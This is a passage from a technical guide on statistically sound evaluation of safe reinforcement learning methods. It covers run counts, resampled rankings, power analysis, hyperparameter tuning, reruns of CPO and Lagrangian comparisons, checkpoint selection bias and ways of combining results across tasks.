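Three clean runs are thus consistent with a method that fails more often than it succeeds. The limit assumes that the evaluator labels each run correctly and that later runs use the same task and settings. It depends on the number of training runs, so ten policies with 1,000 clean episodes each still give a limit of 26%, even though those episodes are strong evidence about each individual policy.

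*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a similar interval for the chance that a new seed reaches the second phase of a task. When none of 50 seeds reaches it, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. The formula above gives 5.8% for 50 runs. The upper limits differ because the paper uses a two-sided interval from another formula.

One unsafe run among ten raises the upper limit from 26% to 39%. Comparing two methods is harder still. Even if both had the same underlying rate of unsafe runs, a gap at least as large as none in ten versus three in ten would arise by chance about 21% of the time.

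### How to calculate the chance that one method outranks another

Intervals for return and cost do not directly give the uncertainty of a ranking, because the ranking depends on both measures and on a threshold. Resampling the runs does. Take these invented results, with a cost threshold of 25:

| Run | A: return, cost | B: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58, 20 | 48, 14 |
| 2 | 60, 21 | 50, 15 |
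| 3 | 61, 22 | 50, 15 |
| 4 | 62, 22 | 50, 15 |
| 5 | 64, 35 | 52, 16 |
| Mean | 61, 24 | 50, 15 |

Under the usual rule, A ranks first because both methods meet the threshold on average and A has the higher return. To see how far this depends on the particular runs, the evaluator can do the following:

1. Average the episodes within each run, and keep each run's return and cost together.
2. Draw five runs at random from A's five, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for B.
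3. Average the drawn runs and apply the ranking rule to the averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, and count how often each method ranks first and how often no method qualifies.

B always qualifies, and A always has the higher return, so A ranks first whenever its average cost stays within the threshold. That happens when the run with a cost of 35 appears at most once in the draw. That run is absent from 32.8% of draws and appears once in 41.0%, so A ranks first in 74% of draws and B in 26%.

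The 74% measures how sensitive the result is to the particular runs collected, not the probability that A is truly better. With five runs it can be badly wrong, because resampling cannot produce an outcome that never occurred. If one in five of A's runs typically has a high cost, about a third of five-run experiments would contain no high-cost run, and the same calculation would then rank A first in every resample.

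If the methods share seeds, the evaluator should draw seed numbers and take both methods' results for each. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* pairs its 50 seeds across methods in this way. Sharing helps when a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

If the two methods' scores have equal spreads and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference and so halves the number of seeds needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that pairing gains nothing when the scores are uncorrelated. The correlation may be low if the two methods soon visit different states, so an evaluator should measure it before planning on fewer seeds. If a benchmark has several tasks, the evaluator also has to resample within each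 task.

### What ten seeds could and could not settle in SafeExplorer

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) tested a version of PPO in which a separate recovery controller takes over when a robot leaves a region marked as safe. They counted falls during training on three simulated robots, with ten seeds per method in the main comparison. On the four-legged Go1, SafeExplorer averaged 830 falls and plain PPO averaged 17,458, a gap so large that no statistical test is needed.

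Other comparisons remained unresolved. A competing method adapted from Recovery RL averaged 1,566 ± 1,033 falls on Go1 at one setting and 2,132 ± 2,164 at another, while SafeExplorer averaged 830 ± 216. SafeExplorer had roughly half the falls or fewer, but Daneshmand and colleagues report p-values of 0.16 and 0.15 and do not claim a difference. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal.) Recalculating from the printed means and standard deviations gives lower p-values, about 0.053 and 0.09, so the first comparison is borderline. The competing method's results vary so much between runs that ten runs give only a rough estimate of its average.

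The choice of seeds reversed one ranking. On HalfCheetah, a stripped-down variant of SafeExplorer had a return of 3,870 with five seeds, just above the full method's 3,855 with ten. In a separate batch of ten seeds, the variant's return was only 2,608. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that the size of the gain they attribute to one component depends on the batch.

The number of successful runs depends on how success is defined. In *SafeExplorer*, a run succeeds if a moving average of its return reaches a fixed threshold and stays there for a full window. Under this rule, SafeExplorer succeeds in all 10 runs on Go1 and PPO in 5, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). If one crossing is enough, PPO also succeeds in all 10, and the two methods tie. Daneshmand and colleagues keep the stricter rule because a single noisy evaluation can produce a crossing. That choice is reasonable,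 but a reader who saw only the success counts would draw different conclusions from the same training runs depending on the rule.

On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and two other methods each succeeded in 5 of 10. With so few runs, this gap is no evidence that the methods differ (p = 0.65).

### Planning the number of runs in advance

A power analysis estimates how many runs are needed to detect a gap of a given size. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal methods and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two methods with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and a true gap $\delta$, the number of runs per method is approximately

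$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a gap half as large between two methods takes four times as many runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gap takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gap takes 44, and a 2-point gap takes 99.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread, then calculating how many runs are needed to detect the smallest improvement that would matter. Using the gap observed in the pilot instead is risky, because the pilot may exaggerate the gap by chance and make the main study too small. The estimated spread is also uncertain. Even for a normal distribution, ten runs leave the true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the number of runs required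 could be anywhere from about half to more than three times the calculated figure.

Comparing one method with a fixed threshold removes the factor of 2 from the sample-size formula, because the threshold has no uncertainty. On Li and colleagues' Push task, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the threshold by 1.2, with a spread of 5.0. If those are the true excess and standard deviation, detecting the excess would take about 137 runs instead of the five in the study. Few evaluators will do that many runs, and for most applications an excess that small would not justify them.

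### Adding runs until the result is clear

An evaluator who does not know the gap between two methods in advance can add runs in batches. Running an ordinary significance test after each batch is not valid, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Testing five times at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of declaring two equal methods different.

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, designed a test that corrects for checking the results repeatedly and for comparing several methods at once. The evaluator starts with, for example, five runs per method and applies a permutation test, which shuffles the method labels on the scores, recalculates the gap between methods, and checks how often shuffling produces a gap at least as large as the real one. If the result is unclear, the evaluator adds five more runs per method and tests again, up to a maximum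 set beforehand.

On a HalfCheetah task without safety constraints, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, ten runs separated SAC from two other methods, but even the maximum of 30 did not separate it from PPO. Mathieu and colleagues read the SAC–PPO result on Hopper as equal performance. Calling it undecided is safer, because 30 runs could miss a small real difference.

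A permutation test also shows why three runs per method are too few. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.10. Getting below 0.05 takes at least four runs per method, and four are enough only if the two methods' scores do not overlap.

*AdaStop* compares methods on one score for one task, so a safety comparison needs separate tests of return and cost, with a correction for running two tests. For small samples, its guarantee covers only whether the two score distributions differ in any way. A claim about their means relies on larger samples.

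Two later methods adapt the number of evaluation episodes instead. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares success rates this way, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to other scores. Both help someone choose between two finished policies, but they don't show whether retraining would give the same order.

### When more runs cost too much

Runs take a lot of computation, and many papers report only a few. Among 18 papers from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning that used the MuJoCo robot tasks, Mathieu and colleagues found that 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten. They acknowledge that doing many runs is impossible when each takes weeks or months, as in training a large language model, and add that every run has an environmental impact.

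The objection that more runs take too much computing time is now much weaker for small simulated tasks. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their two-week comparison would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Reveron-Fonseca's whole study of 188 runs took about 30 hours on a laptop processor. Evaluators can also shift runs from tasks that need fewer to tasks that need more. For example, CRAX uses ten seeds per task, which is more than most purposes require on Point Goal but too few on Point Push.

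A few seeds are sometimes enough. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its three-seed results largely held with six. The six include the original three, so this is weaker support than it seems, but it doesn't take many runs to detect large, consistent gaps between methods.

An evaluator who cannot do even five runs per method can still make a narrower claim, about a single trained model rather than the method that produced it. A developer about to deploy a particular model needs to know how that model behaves, and thousands of test episodes can establish this without any retraining. An evaluator who ranks methods on two or three runs each should publish every run's return and cost and leave close pairs unranked.

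## Tuning each method fairly and checking results against reruns

A method can rank low because its hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, are poorly tuned. Running more seeds only measures the poorly tuned version more precisely. A few hyperparameters control the safety mechanism, such as the step size of a Lagrange multiplier. Most belong to the underlying learning algorithm, and changing those alone can reorder a safety ranking.

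### Settings that have nothing to do with safety

Tomilin and colleagues took CRAX's basic PPO settings from Brax, an earlier simulation library whose defaults suit training robots to move without safety constraints. To see how much this choice mattered, they changed one setting at a time on three tasks at the easiest level, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run.

One of the settings was PPO's clip range $\epsilon$. If an update multiplies the probability of an action by $\rho$, and the action turned out better than average by $A$, PPO maximizes

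$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.3$, making a good action more than 30% likelier brings no further gain. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the gain stops at 10%. Another setting, the entropy coefficient, sets the size of a bonus for random behavior, which keeps the agent exploring. The defaults are a clip range of 0.3, an entropy coefficient of 0.005 and a learning rate of 0.0005. On Point Push, the block-pushing task, the results were as follows (return, then cost):

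| Change from the defaults | FOCOPS | P3O | PPO with PID multiplier | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3, 24.2 | 34.0, 25.3 | 31.4, 25.2 | 25.3, 24.6 |
| Clip range 0.2 | no such setting | 66.7, 25.4 | 75.3, 24.9 | 74.7, 25.1 |
| Clip range 0.1 | no such setting | 82.1, 25.9 | 81.4, 25.1 | 81.2, 24.9 |
| Entropy coefficient 0 | 53.5, 26.4 | 9.8, 24.6 | 4.0, 21.1 | 4.7, 24.6 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 | 29.3, 24.8 | 74.5, 25.7 | 69.7, 24.9 | 70.1, 25.0 |
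| Learning rate doubled | 47.7, 24.9 | 60.2, 25.3 | 58.4, 24.7 | 51.4, 25.1 |

FOCOPS leads by a wide margin with the default settings. With a clip range of 0.1, the other three methods score 81 to 82 and overtake FOCOPS, although the PID version and P3O end just over the threshold of 25. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, because all three methods gain about 50 points and a clip range of 0.2 already produces most of that gain.

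FOCOPS has no clip range, so it needs its own tuning for a fair comparison. Its nearest equivalent is a KL coefficient, which controls how far each update moves the policy. In a separate set of runs, lowering that coefficient from 1.5 to 0.5 raised FOCOPS's return from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. FOCOPS still finished 10 points behind the other methods, even though it trained for longer, at 500 million steps. But a 10-point gap means little with three seeds. For example, with the default settings and 500 million steps, FOCOPS's return was 52.8 over three seeds here and 64.3 over ten seeds in the main CRAX comparison. It is therefore still unclear which method is best on Point Push after tuning.

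The main comparison used the defaults throughout. FOCOPS had six wins in it, including all three levels of Point Push, and at least the win on the easiest level depends on the clip range.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't solve this. Raising the entropy coefficient to 0.02 for all four methods moves FOCOPS from first to last on Point Push, because the change more than doubles the others' returns and nearly halves its own. On Reacher Reach, the robot-arm task, three values of the coefficient give three different winners:

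| Entropy coefficient | FOCOPS | P3O | PPO with PID multiplier | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.8, 22.1 | 29.4, 23.5 | 11.0, 23.3 | 11.8, 32.0 |
| 0.005 (default) | 112.9, 24.3 | 28.9, 32.2 | 48.8, 25.4 | 38.0, 25.6 |
| 0.02 | 111.5, 24.3 | 65.8, 22.3 | 110.5, 24.4 | 117.3, 24.3 |

PPO-Lagrangian's lead in the last row is too small to trust. Its rise from 38 to 117 is harder to dismiss. A reader who saw only the default row would conclude that FOCOPS is about three times as good as PPO-Lagrangian.

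The settings of the safety mechanism mostly mattered less, except for the discount PPO-Sauté applies to its safety budget, which CRAX sets to 0.99. With a discount of 0.95, PPO-Sauté's cost was 84 to 102 on the three tasks. At 0.999, it met the threshold on all three, but its return was slightly negative on Point Goal and Point Push. Tomilin and colleagues didn't test any values between 0.99 and 0.999, so PPO-Sauté may be a better method than its CRAX results suggest.

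### Two results for the same settings

The CRAX sweeps also contain a rerun of the main experiment. For five methods, Tomilin and colleagues trained the default configuration again for 500 million steps, with three seeds instead of ten. These are the returns on Reacher Reach:

| Method | Main comparison, ten seeds | Sweep, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Sauté | 176.6 | 24.8 |
| FOCOPS | 149.4 | 120.7 |
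| PPO-Lagrangian | 100.2 | 56.8 |
| P3O | 98.6 | 31.4 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 89.4 | 67.9 |

PPO-Sauté drops from first in the main comparison to last in the sweep. All five methods did worse in the sweep, which suggests that something besides the seeds differed, although three unlucky seeds could explain PPO-Sauté's drop. If something else did differ, the published list of settings omits it. The sweep is still useful for comparing settings, but its returns on this task shouldn't be compared with those in the main comparison.

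### CPO against Lagrangian baselines

The comparison between CPO and Lagrangian methods has one of the longest histories of reruns in the field. In 2017, *Constrained Policy Optimization* tested CPO against a baseline that adjusts a multiplier by the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian. Robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. Each experiment used five or ten seeds.

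CPO kept its cost close to the limit throughout training. The baseline usually met the limit by the end but often over- or undercorrected along the way. For example, in the circle task with the ant robot, the baseline looked safe until the robot learned to run, and then its cost spiked before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the simple point robot safe but could sharply reduce its return.

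In all but one of these experiments, the methods constrained a padded cost, which was the true cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. The comparison of the two methods also used the padded cost, so it didn't directly measure the harm that occurred. In a separate test, CPO nearly met the limit on the true cost without the padding and did better with it.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite on Safety Gym. On a scale where 0 means no violation and 1 means as much as plain PPO, CPO scored 0.35 with the Point robot, 0.36 with the Car and 1.07 with Doggo. Neither Lagrangian method scored above 0.06 with any robot. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, so unfamiliarity with CPO probably doesn't explain the difference.

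Ray and colleagues left out the learned padding, used larger networks, and tested on layouts that changed every episode, so the two papers don't show which change mattered most. The 2017 test suggests that the missing padding was not the whole explanation, though it may matter more on harder tasks. Running CPO on Safety Gym with and without the padding would show how much it matters there.

Results from *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with more types of robot and moving hazards, matched those from Safety Gym. On average across four selected test suites, the Lagrangian methods as a group were the safest, while CPO and PCPO kept returns close to an unconstrained agent's but were less safe, especially with complex robots. The evaluation used the same shared settings, such as the learning rate, for every method, then tuned the settings specific to each one. This gives more tuning to methods with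 more settings of their own, such as a multiplier's learning rate.

In newer comparisons on goal tasks, CPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian but got less reward. These are the results given earlier from Wagner and colleagues, who used the SafePO library, and from Tetteh and Fleming.

| Comparison | Cost threshold | CPO compared with Lagrangian methods |
|---|---|---|
| *Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2017 | Set for each task | Closer to the limit during training, with no loss of return |
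| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | 25 | Less safe, with two to three times the return |
| *GUARD*, 2023 | 0 | Less safe, with higher return |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2025, Point Goal | 0 | Safer, with lower return |
| Tetteh and Fleming, 2026, PointGoal1 | 25 | Safer, with much lower return |

The threshold doesn't explain the disagreement, since both sides include results with thresholds of 0 and 25. In the table's results since 2019, CPO never wins on both return and cost. Sometimes it has high return and high cost, and sometimes low return and low cost. The outcome seems to depend on the tasks, code and settings, so any claim that CPO is safer or less safe is about a particular setup.

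### Whether a PID multiplier helps

When Stooke and colleagues introduced the PID multiplier in 2020, they reported that it performed better than the ordinary Lagrangian update and was less sensitive to settings. Independent reruns have been less favorable. *Saute RL* reported no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after "significant tuning efforts". On a task where a car drives to goals, both had a task score of 2.91. The PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

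The most thorough rerun is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They first replaced the automatically updated multiplier with fixed ones. On each of four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, they trained PPO with 25 different multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each. Cost crossed the limit of 25 at a multiplier of about 0.7 for pushing a box, 0.8 for circling, 2.3 for reaching goals and 4.3 for pressing buttons. A single fixed penalty would therefore be too lax on some tasks and too strict on others.

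The ordinary automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. In theory, a fixed multiplier at the ideal value should do as well as any. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gain to the different path learning takes when the multiplier changes during training. The PID update could reduce oscillation, but it needed careful tuning and was not consistently better.

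A revised version from March 2026 extends the study to eight tasks and two cost limits per task. The best method changed between tasks, and between limits on the same task. The PID version met the limit of 25 on the button task, but the ordinary update did not. No method qualified on the goal task at that limit.

This is good evidence that neither update is best everywhere, but weaker evidence about PID control itself. The revised study tried only one set of PID gains, with the derivative term, which reacts to rising cost, set to zero. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge the single configuration and say it reflects the most common practice.

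Newer variants raise the same issue. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures of the ordinary and PID updates to sensitivity to settings and delayed reactions. It reports that its own controller cuts violations by up to 74% and average cost by up to 67%, though these are best-case results from the method's developers. The new framework also includes both older updates as special cases, so a search over all its settings covers more options than a search over either one. A fair test would give all three methods the same number of trials.

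### One name, several implementations

Two libraries can implement the same method differently. Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX against OmniSafe by training PPO-Lagrangian in both, with ten seeds and two million steps, on a task where an ant robot has to obey a speed limit. Both versions ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25. But CRAX reached that return after about 1.0 million steps and OmniSafe after about 1.9 million, and CRAX exceeded the cost threshold by less on the way. An evaluator who stopped at one million steps would have found a large difference between the two implementations.

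Some of the causes are known. The simulators calculate contacts differently, and the two PPO versions have different network sizes and optimizer defaults. CRAX also squeezes actions smoothly into the allowed range, while OmniSafe samples them without limits and the simulator clips any that fall outside the range. Early in training, the effort penalty on these large samples lowers OmniSafe's return, which starts at about −175, compared with about −10 for CRAX.

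Settings differ too. These are the values behind two recent sets of PPO-Lagrangian and PID results:

| Setting | Spoor and colleagues, using OmniSafe | CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | 64 | 1,024 |
| Training steps | 35 million | 500 million |
| PID gains (proportional, integral, derivative) | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0 | 10, 0.01, 0.01 |

The gains are in different units because CRAX updates its multipliers from cost per step rather than cost per episode. In a 1,000-step episode, a gain of 10 in CRAX is equivalent to a gain of 0.01 applied to the episode's total cost. The ratio of proportional to integral gain is easier to compare. It is 1,000 in CRAX, 10 in *Saute RL*'s test and 1 in Spoor and colleagues' study. All three versions are called PID-Lagrangian, but they would react quite differently to the same violation.

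OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and otherwise it may violate the constraint. Wagner and colleagues avoided differences between libraries by adding their method to SafePO and running the baselines there as well. This doesn't show whether SafePO's CPO behaves like OmniSafe's, though. Testing that would require running both on the same task with the same settings.

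Reinforcement learning had this problem well before safety benchmarks became common. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Henderson and colleagues stressed in 2018 that settings, network design and implementation details can strongly affect conclusions. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues found that code details explained a substantial part of the apparent gains of some policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. The CRAX sweeps show how large such effects can be when the ranking also depends on a cost threshold.

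### Picking the best checkpoint

Training usually saves checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at different stages. Spoor and colleagues ask whether a Lagrangian method should have to behave well throughout training or only produce one good checkpoint to deploy. The 2025 version of their study compared the peak performance of the two updates. The results table in the revised version instead reports averages over the last 5% of training.

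Deploying the best checkpoint is reasonable. Reporting the score that got it chosen is not, because that score is partly luck. Suppose that a method saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true cost of 28, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5. Each checkpoint has a 27% chance of measuring below 25, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.73^{20} \approx 99.8\%.$$

The evaluator would almost certainly find a "safe" policy where none exists. Return has the same bias. If all 20 checkpoints have a true return of 50 with the same noise, the highest measured return will be about 59 on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes removes both errors.

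Choosing settings works the same way. Suppose the average over three seeds has a standard error of 6 points and changing the settings has no real effect. The best of 11 configurations will look about 9.5 points better than it is, and the best of three about 5 points better. A method tuned over 11 configurations would therefore appear more than 4 points better than an equally good rival tuned over three.

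### A tuning protocol

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving every algorithm a comparable opportunity to do well, which need not mean identical settings. In practice, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. **Choose baselines that match the claim.** Beating plain PPO on safety is expected of any safety method. A new Lagrangian variant needs comparison with tuned versions of the existing ones. Before using a baseline, check that it roughly reproduces a published result.
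2. **Give each method the same budget.** Fix the number of configurations, seeds and training steps, and publish the ranges searched. Include general settings such as the clip range as well as those of the safety mechanism. On fast simulators this is affordable. Four methods with 11 configurations and three seeds each make 132 runs. At the speed Tomilin and colleagues measured for PPO on Reacher Reach, 300 million steps take about 8 minutes, so the whole search would take about 18 hours on one graphics processor.
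3. **State a selection rule that covers return and cost.** One option is to take the highest return among configurations that meet the threshold, or the lowest cost if none does. The rule can matter a great deal. On Point Push, choosing by return alone gives P3O a clip range of 0.1, with a return of 82.1 and a cost of 25.9. If cost may not exceed 25.0, the best P3O configuration in the 300-million-step sweep has a return of only 38.0. Including the training target in the search could help, since P3O with a clip range of 0.1 and a target of 24 might finish just under 25.
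4. **Test with new seeds.** Once the settings are fixed, train each method again with seeds that played no part in the tuning, and report only those runs. Spoor and colleagues' results show why. On the circling task, they chose a fixed multiplier because the smoothed cost curve crossed 25 there, but the reported cost at that multiplier was 4.75.
5. **Decide in advance which checkpoint counts.** The final policy is the simplest choice. If the evaluator selects a checkpoint instead, every method should have the same number to choose from, with one set of episodes for choosing and another for the reported score.
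6. **Publish the default results beside the tuned ones.** A developer with no time to tune needs to know how a method performs out of the box. On Point Push, that developer would do best with FOCOPS, while one who can tune might prefer PPO-Lagrangian.

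## Combining many tasks into one ranking

A benchmark with many tasks gives each method many results, and an aggregation rule turns them into one score or order. Tomilin and colleagues summarize CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, which count as 24 separate tasks below, by each method's number of wins (highest return among the safe methods) and the share of tasks on which it is safe. The last two columns follow from their published costs:

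| Method | Wins | Tasks kept safe | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 19.0 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 15.0 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 18.3 | 36.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 16.2 | 25.3 |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 225.6 | 1,244.7 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% | 16.7 | 26.5 |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 50% | 64.4 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 120.3 | 480.5 |

P3O ranks first by wins, and PPO-Lagrangian ranks first by the share of tasks on which it stays within the safety limit. The ranking by wins is more useful to a developer who can train all eight methods on a new task, test them and deploy the best safe one, because if P3O produces an unsafe policy, the developer has wasted only one training run. The ranking by share of safe tasks is more useful to a developer who has to pick one method in advance and use whatever policy it produces.

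Ranking methods by their number of wins ignores how large each win is. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O wins with a return of 0.1, against 0.0 for the other four methods within the limit. That counts as much as FOCOPS's win on the hardest level of Point Push, where it earns 40.8 and the runner-up earns 5.9. Counting wins also ignores how unsafe a method is on the tasks it loses. Plain PPO ties with PPO-Lagrangian because it wins two tasks where the threshold doesn't bind, yet it is unsafe on 21 of the 24 tasks.

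The share of safe tasks has the opposite weakness, since it ignores return. On the hardest level of Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS both count as safe, although PPO-Lagrangian's return is 18.5 and FOCOPS's is 125.4.

### Averaging across tasks

Suppose a method has a normalized cost (cost divided by the threshold) of 0.2 on four tasks and 4.0 on a fifth. The mean is 0.96, which passes a limit of 1, although the method's cost on the fifth task is four times the threshold. Averaging lets unused allowance on easy tasks offset a violation on a hard one. This is reasonable for something like wear on a fleet of robots that divides its time equally among the five tasks, but not if the fifth task is driving near people.

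FOCOPS ranks first on CRAX by mean cost, even though it exceeds the cost threshold on four tasks, one of them by 30%. Its mean cost is low partly because it failed to learn some tasks. On all three levels of Humanoid Velocity, its cost was below 5, but its return was less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three checks on one method's lead in average score. The effect size is the mean difference between two methods divided by the standard deviation of that difference across tasks, and Oh treats 0.2 or less as negligible. The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leader does better, which should be above 60%. The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would eliminate the lead, which should be above 20%.

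FOCOPS's lead over PPO-Lagrangian in mean cost fails all three checks. The effect size is 0.16. FOCOPS has the lower cost on only 11 of 24 tasks (46%). Removing three tasks (12.5%) puts PPO-Lagrangian ahead, and in each of those three, the FOCOPS agents barely learned to walk.

Such fragile leads are common. Across ten public leaderboards for language, vision and other models, Oh found that more than half of the comparisons among top models failed at least one check. On a language-model test with 57 subjects, Oh found about the same failure rate using only seven of them, so adding similar tasks doesn't necessarily reduce failures. The cutoffs are conventions that Oh offers as diagnostics rather than requirements.

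### The interquartile mean and rare harm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) popularized the interquartile mean in reinforcement learning, which averages the scores left after dropping the top and bottom quarters. Papers at the time usually compared mean or median scores across tasks, often from only three to ten runs. A few tasks can dominate a mean. For example, two agents scored more than 50 times the human level on one Atari game, which raised their averages but revealed little about their performance on the other games. The median avoids this problem, but a method could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median.

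Agarwal and colleagues measured how unreliable the median was by training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drawing small samples from those runs. Medians from a handful of runs varied enough that they could reverse a comparison. Published medians had put the algorithm OTR ahead of another, DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

They recommend four tools:

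- The interquartile mean pools the runs from all tasks before trimming. It detects a given improvement with far fewer runs than the median does.
- A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible value $\tau$. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs per task and normalized scores $x_{m,n}$, it is
$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of scores } x_{m,n} \text{ above } \tau}{M N}.$$
- The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of method $X$ beats a run of method $Y$ on the same task, averaged over tasks:
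$$\frac{P(X_1 > Y_1) + P(X_2 > Y_2) + \dots + P(X_M > Y_M)}{M}.$$
- Resampling within tasks applies the procedure described earlier to each task's runs separately, then recalculates the aggregate score to get a confidence interval. In their tests, the intervals were reliable with about ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

These tools exposed many weak claims. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, one published algorithm had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating the earlier method it was supposed to improve on. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the ranking of algorithms on Atari depended on which aggregate score they used, so they don't present any single score as the right one.

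Their argument for trimming concerns returns, where one spectacular game can distort a summary of general ability. Harm is different, because the extreme runs may be the ones that matter most. Suppose method A has a normalized cost of 0.5 in 16 runs and 6.0 in the other four, while method B has 0.9 in all 20:

| Measure | A | B | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 0.9 | B |
| Interquartile mean | 0.5 | 0.9 | A |
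| Chance of a lower cost than the other method | 80% | 20% | A |
| Share of runs above the threshold | 20% | 0% | B |
| Highest cost | 6.0 | 0.9 | B |

The interquartile mean drops the five highest costs, including all four violations. It would still be 0.5 if those four runs had costs of 600 times the limit. The probability of improvement also favors A, because it counts how often A does less harm but not how much more harm A does in the remaining comparisons.

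Interquartile means can also leave out safety failures in published results. Taking the interquartile mean of the 24 CRAX task costs excludes all four of FOCOPS's violations and six of P3O's seven. Daneshmand and colleagues used interquartile means to compare total falls as well as reward. With ten runs per method, this excludes the two or three runs with the most falls. They also report ordinary means and standard deviations, which are better evidence about falls.

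Trimming a single policy's episodes would be just as misleading, because it would discard the worst tenth of them. Tetteh and Fleming tested CPO policies on PointGoal1 and found that the policies incurred most of their cost in those episodes.

A performance profile suits measurements of harm because it preserves extreme values. If the scores are normalized costs, the curve's height at $\tau = 1$ is the share of runs that exceed the threshold, and at $\tau = 2$ it is the share that exceed twice the threshold. In the example, A's curve stays at 20% until $\tau$ is just below 6, while B's is zero from $\tau = 0.9$ onward.

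### Judging a method by its worst task

An evaluator who wants to claim that a method is safe on every task can score it by its highest normalized cost:

$$\max_{m}\; \frac{C_m}{d_m},$$

where $C_m$ is its cost on task $m$ and $d_m$ is the threshold there. Good results elsewhere cannot compensate for a failure. No method on CRAX passes. PPO-Lagrangian comes closest at 1.01, followed by the PID version at 1.06, P3O at 1.16 and FOCOPS at 1.30. With a tolerance of 5%, only PPO-Lagrangian passes.

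The rule depends on one measurement, and it becomes harder to satisfy as a benchmark grows. Suppose a method is truly safe on all 24 tasks, but noise gives it a 5% chance of measuring as unsafe on each one. The chance of at least one false violation is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%.$$

The highest of many noisy task costs tends to be an overestimate, so the task that appears worst should be retested with new seeds, just as tuned settings should. A worst-task score also ignores return, so without a required minimum return, a method whose robot never moves could rank first.

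### What safety first means across tasks

Ranking safety first and return second is a common rule in constrained optimization, the search for the best solution that satisfies a set of limits. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes the usual version, in which a solution that meets the limits ranks above one that doesn't. If both solutions meet the limits, the one with the better objective value ranks higher, and if neither does, the one with the smaller violation ranks higher.

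With several tasks, the result depends on whether the evaluator applies this rule to each task or to the whole benchmark. Applying it to each CRAX task puts P3O ahead of PPO-Lagrangian on 14 tasks to 10 and ahead of FOCOPS on 13 to 11. P3O also beats each of the other five methods on a majority of tasks. It does so despite exceeding the threshold on seven tasks, because a violation loses it only one task, as a slightly lower return would.

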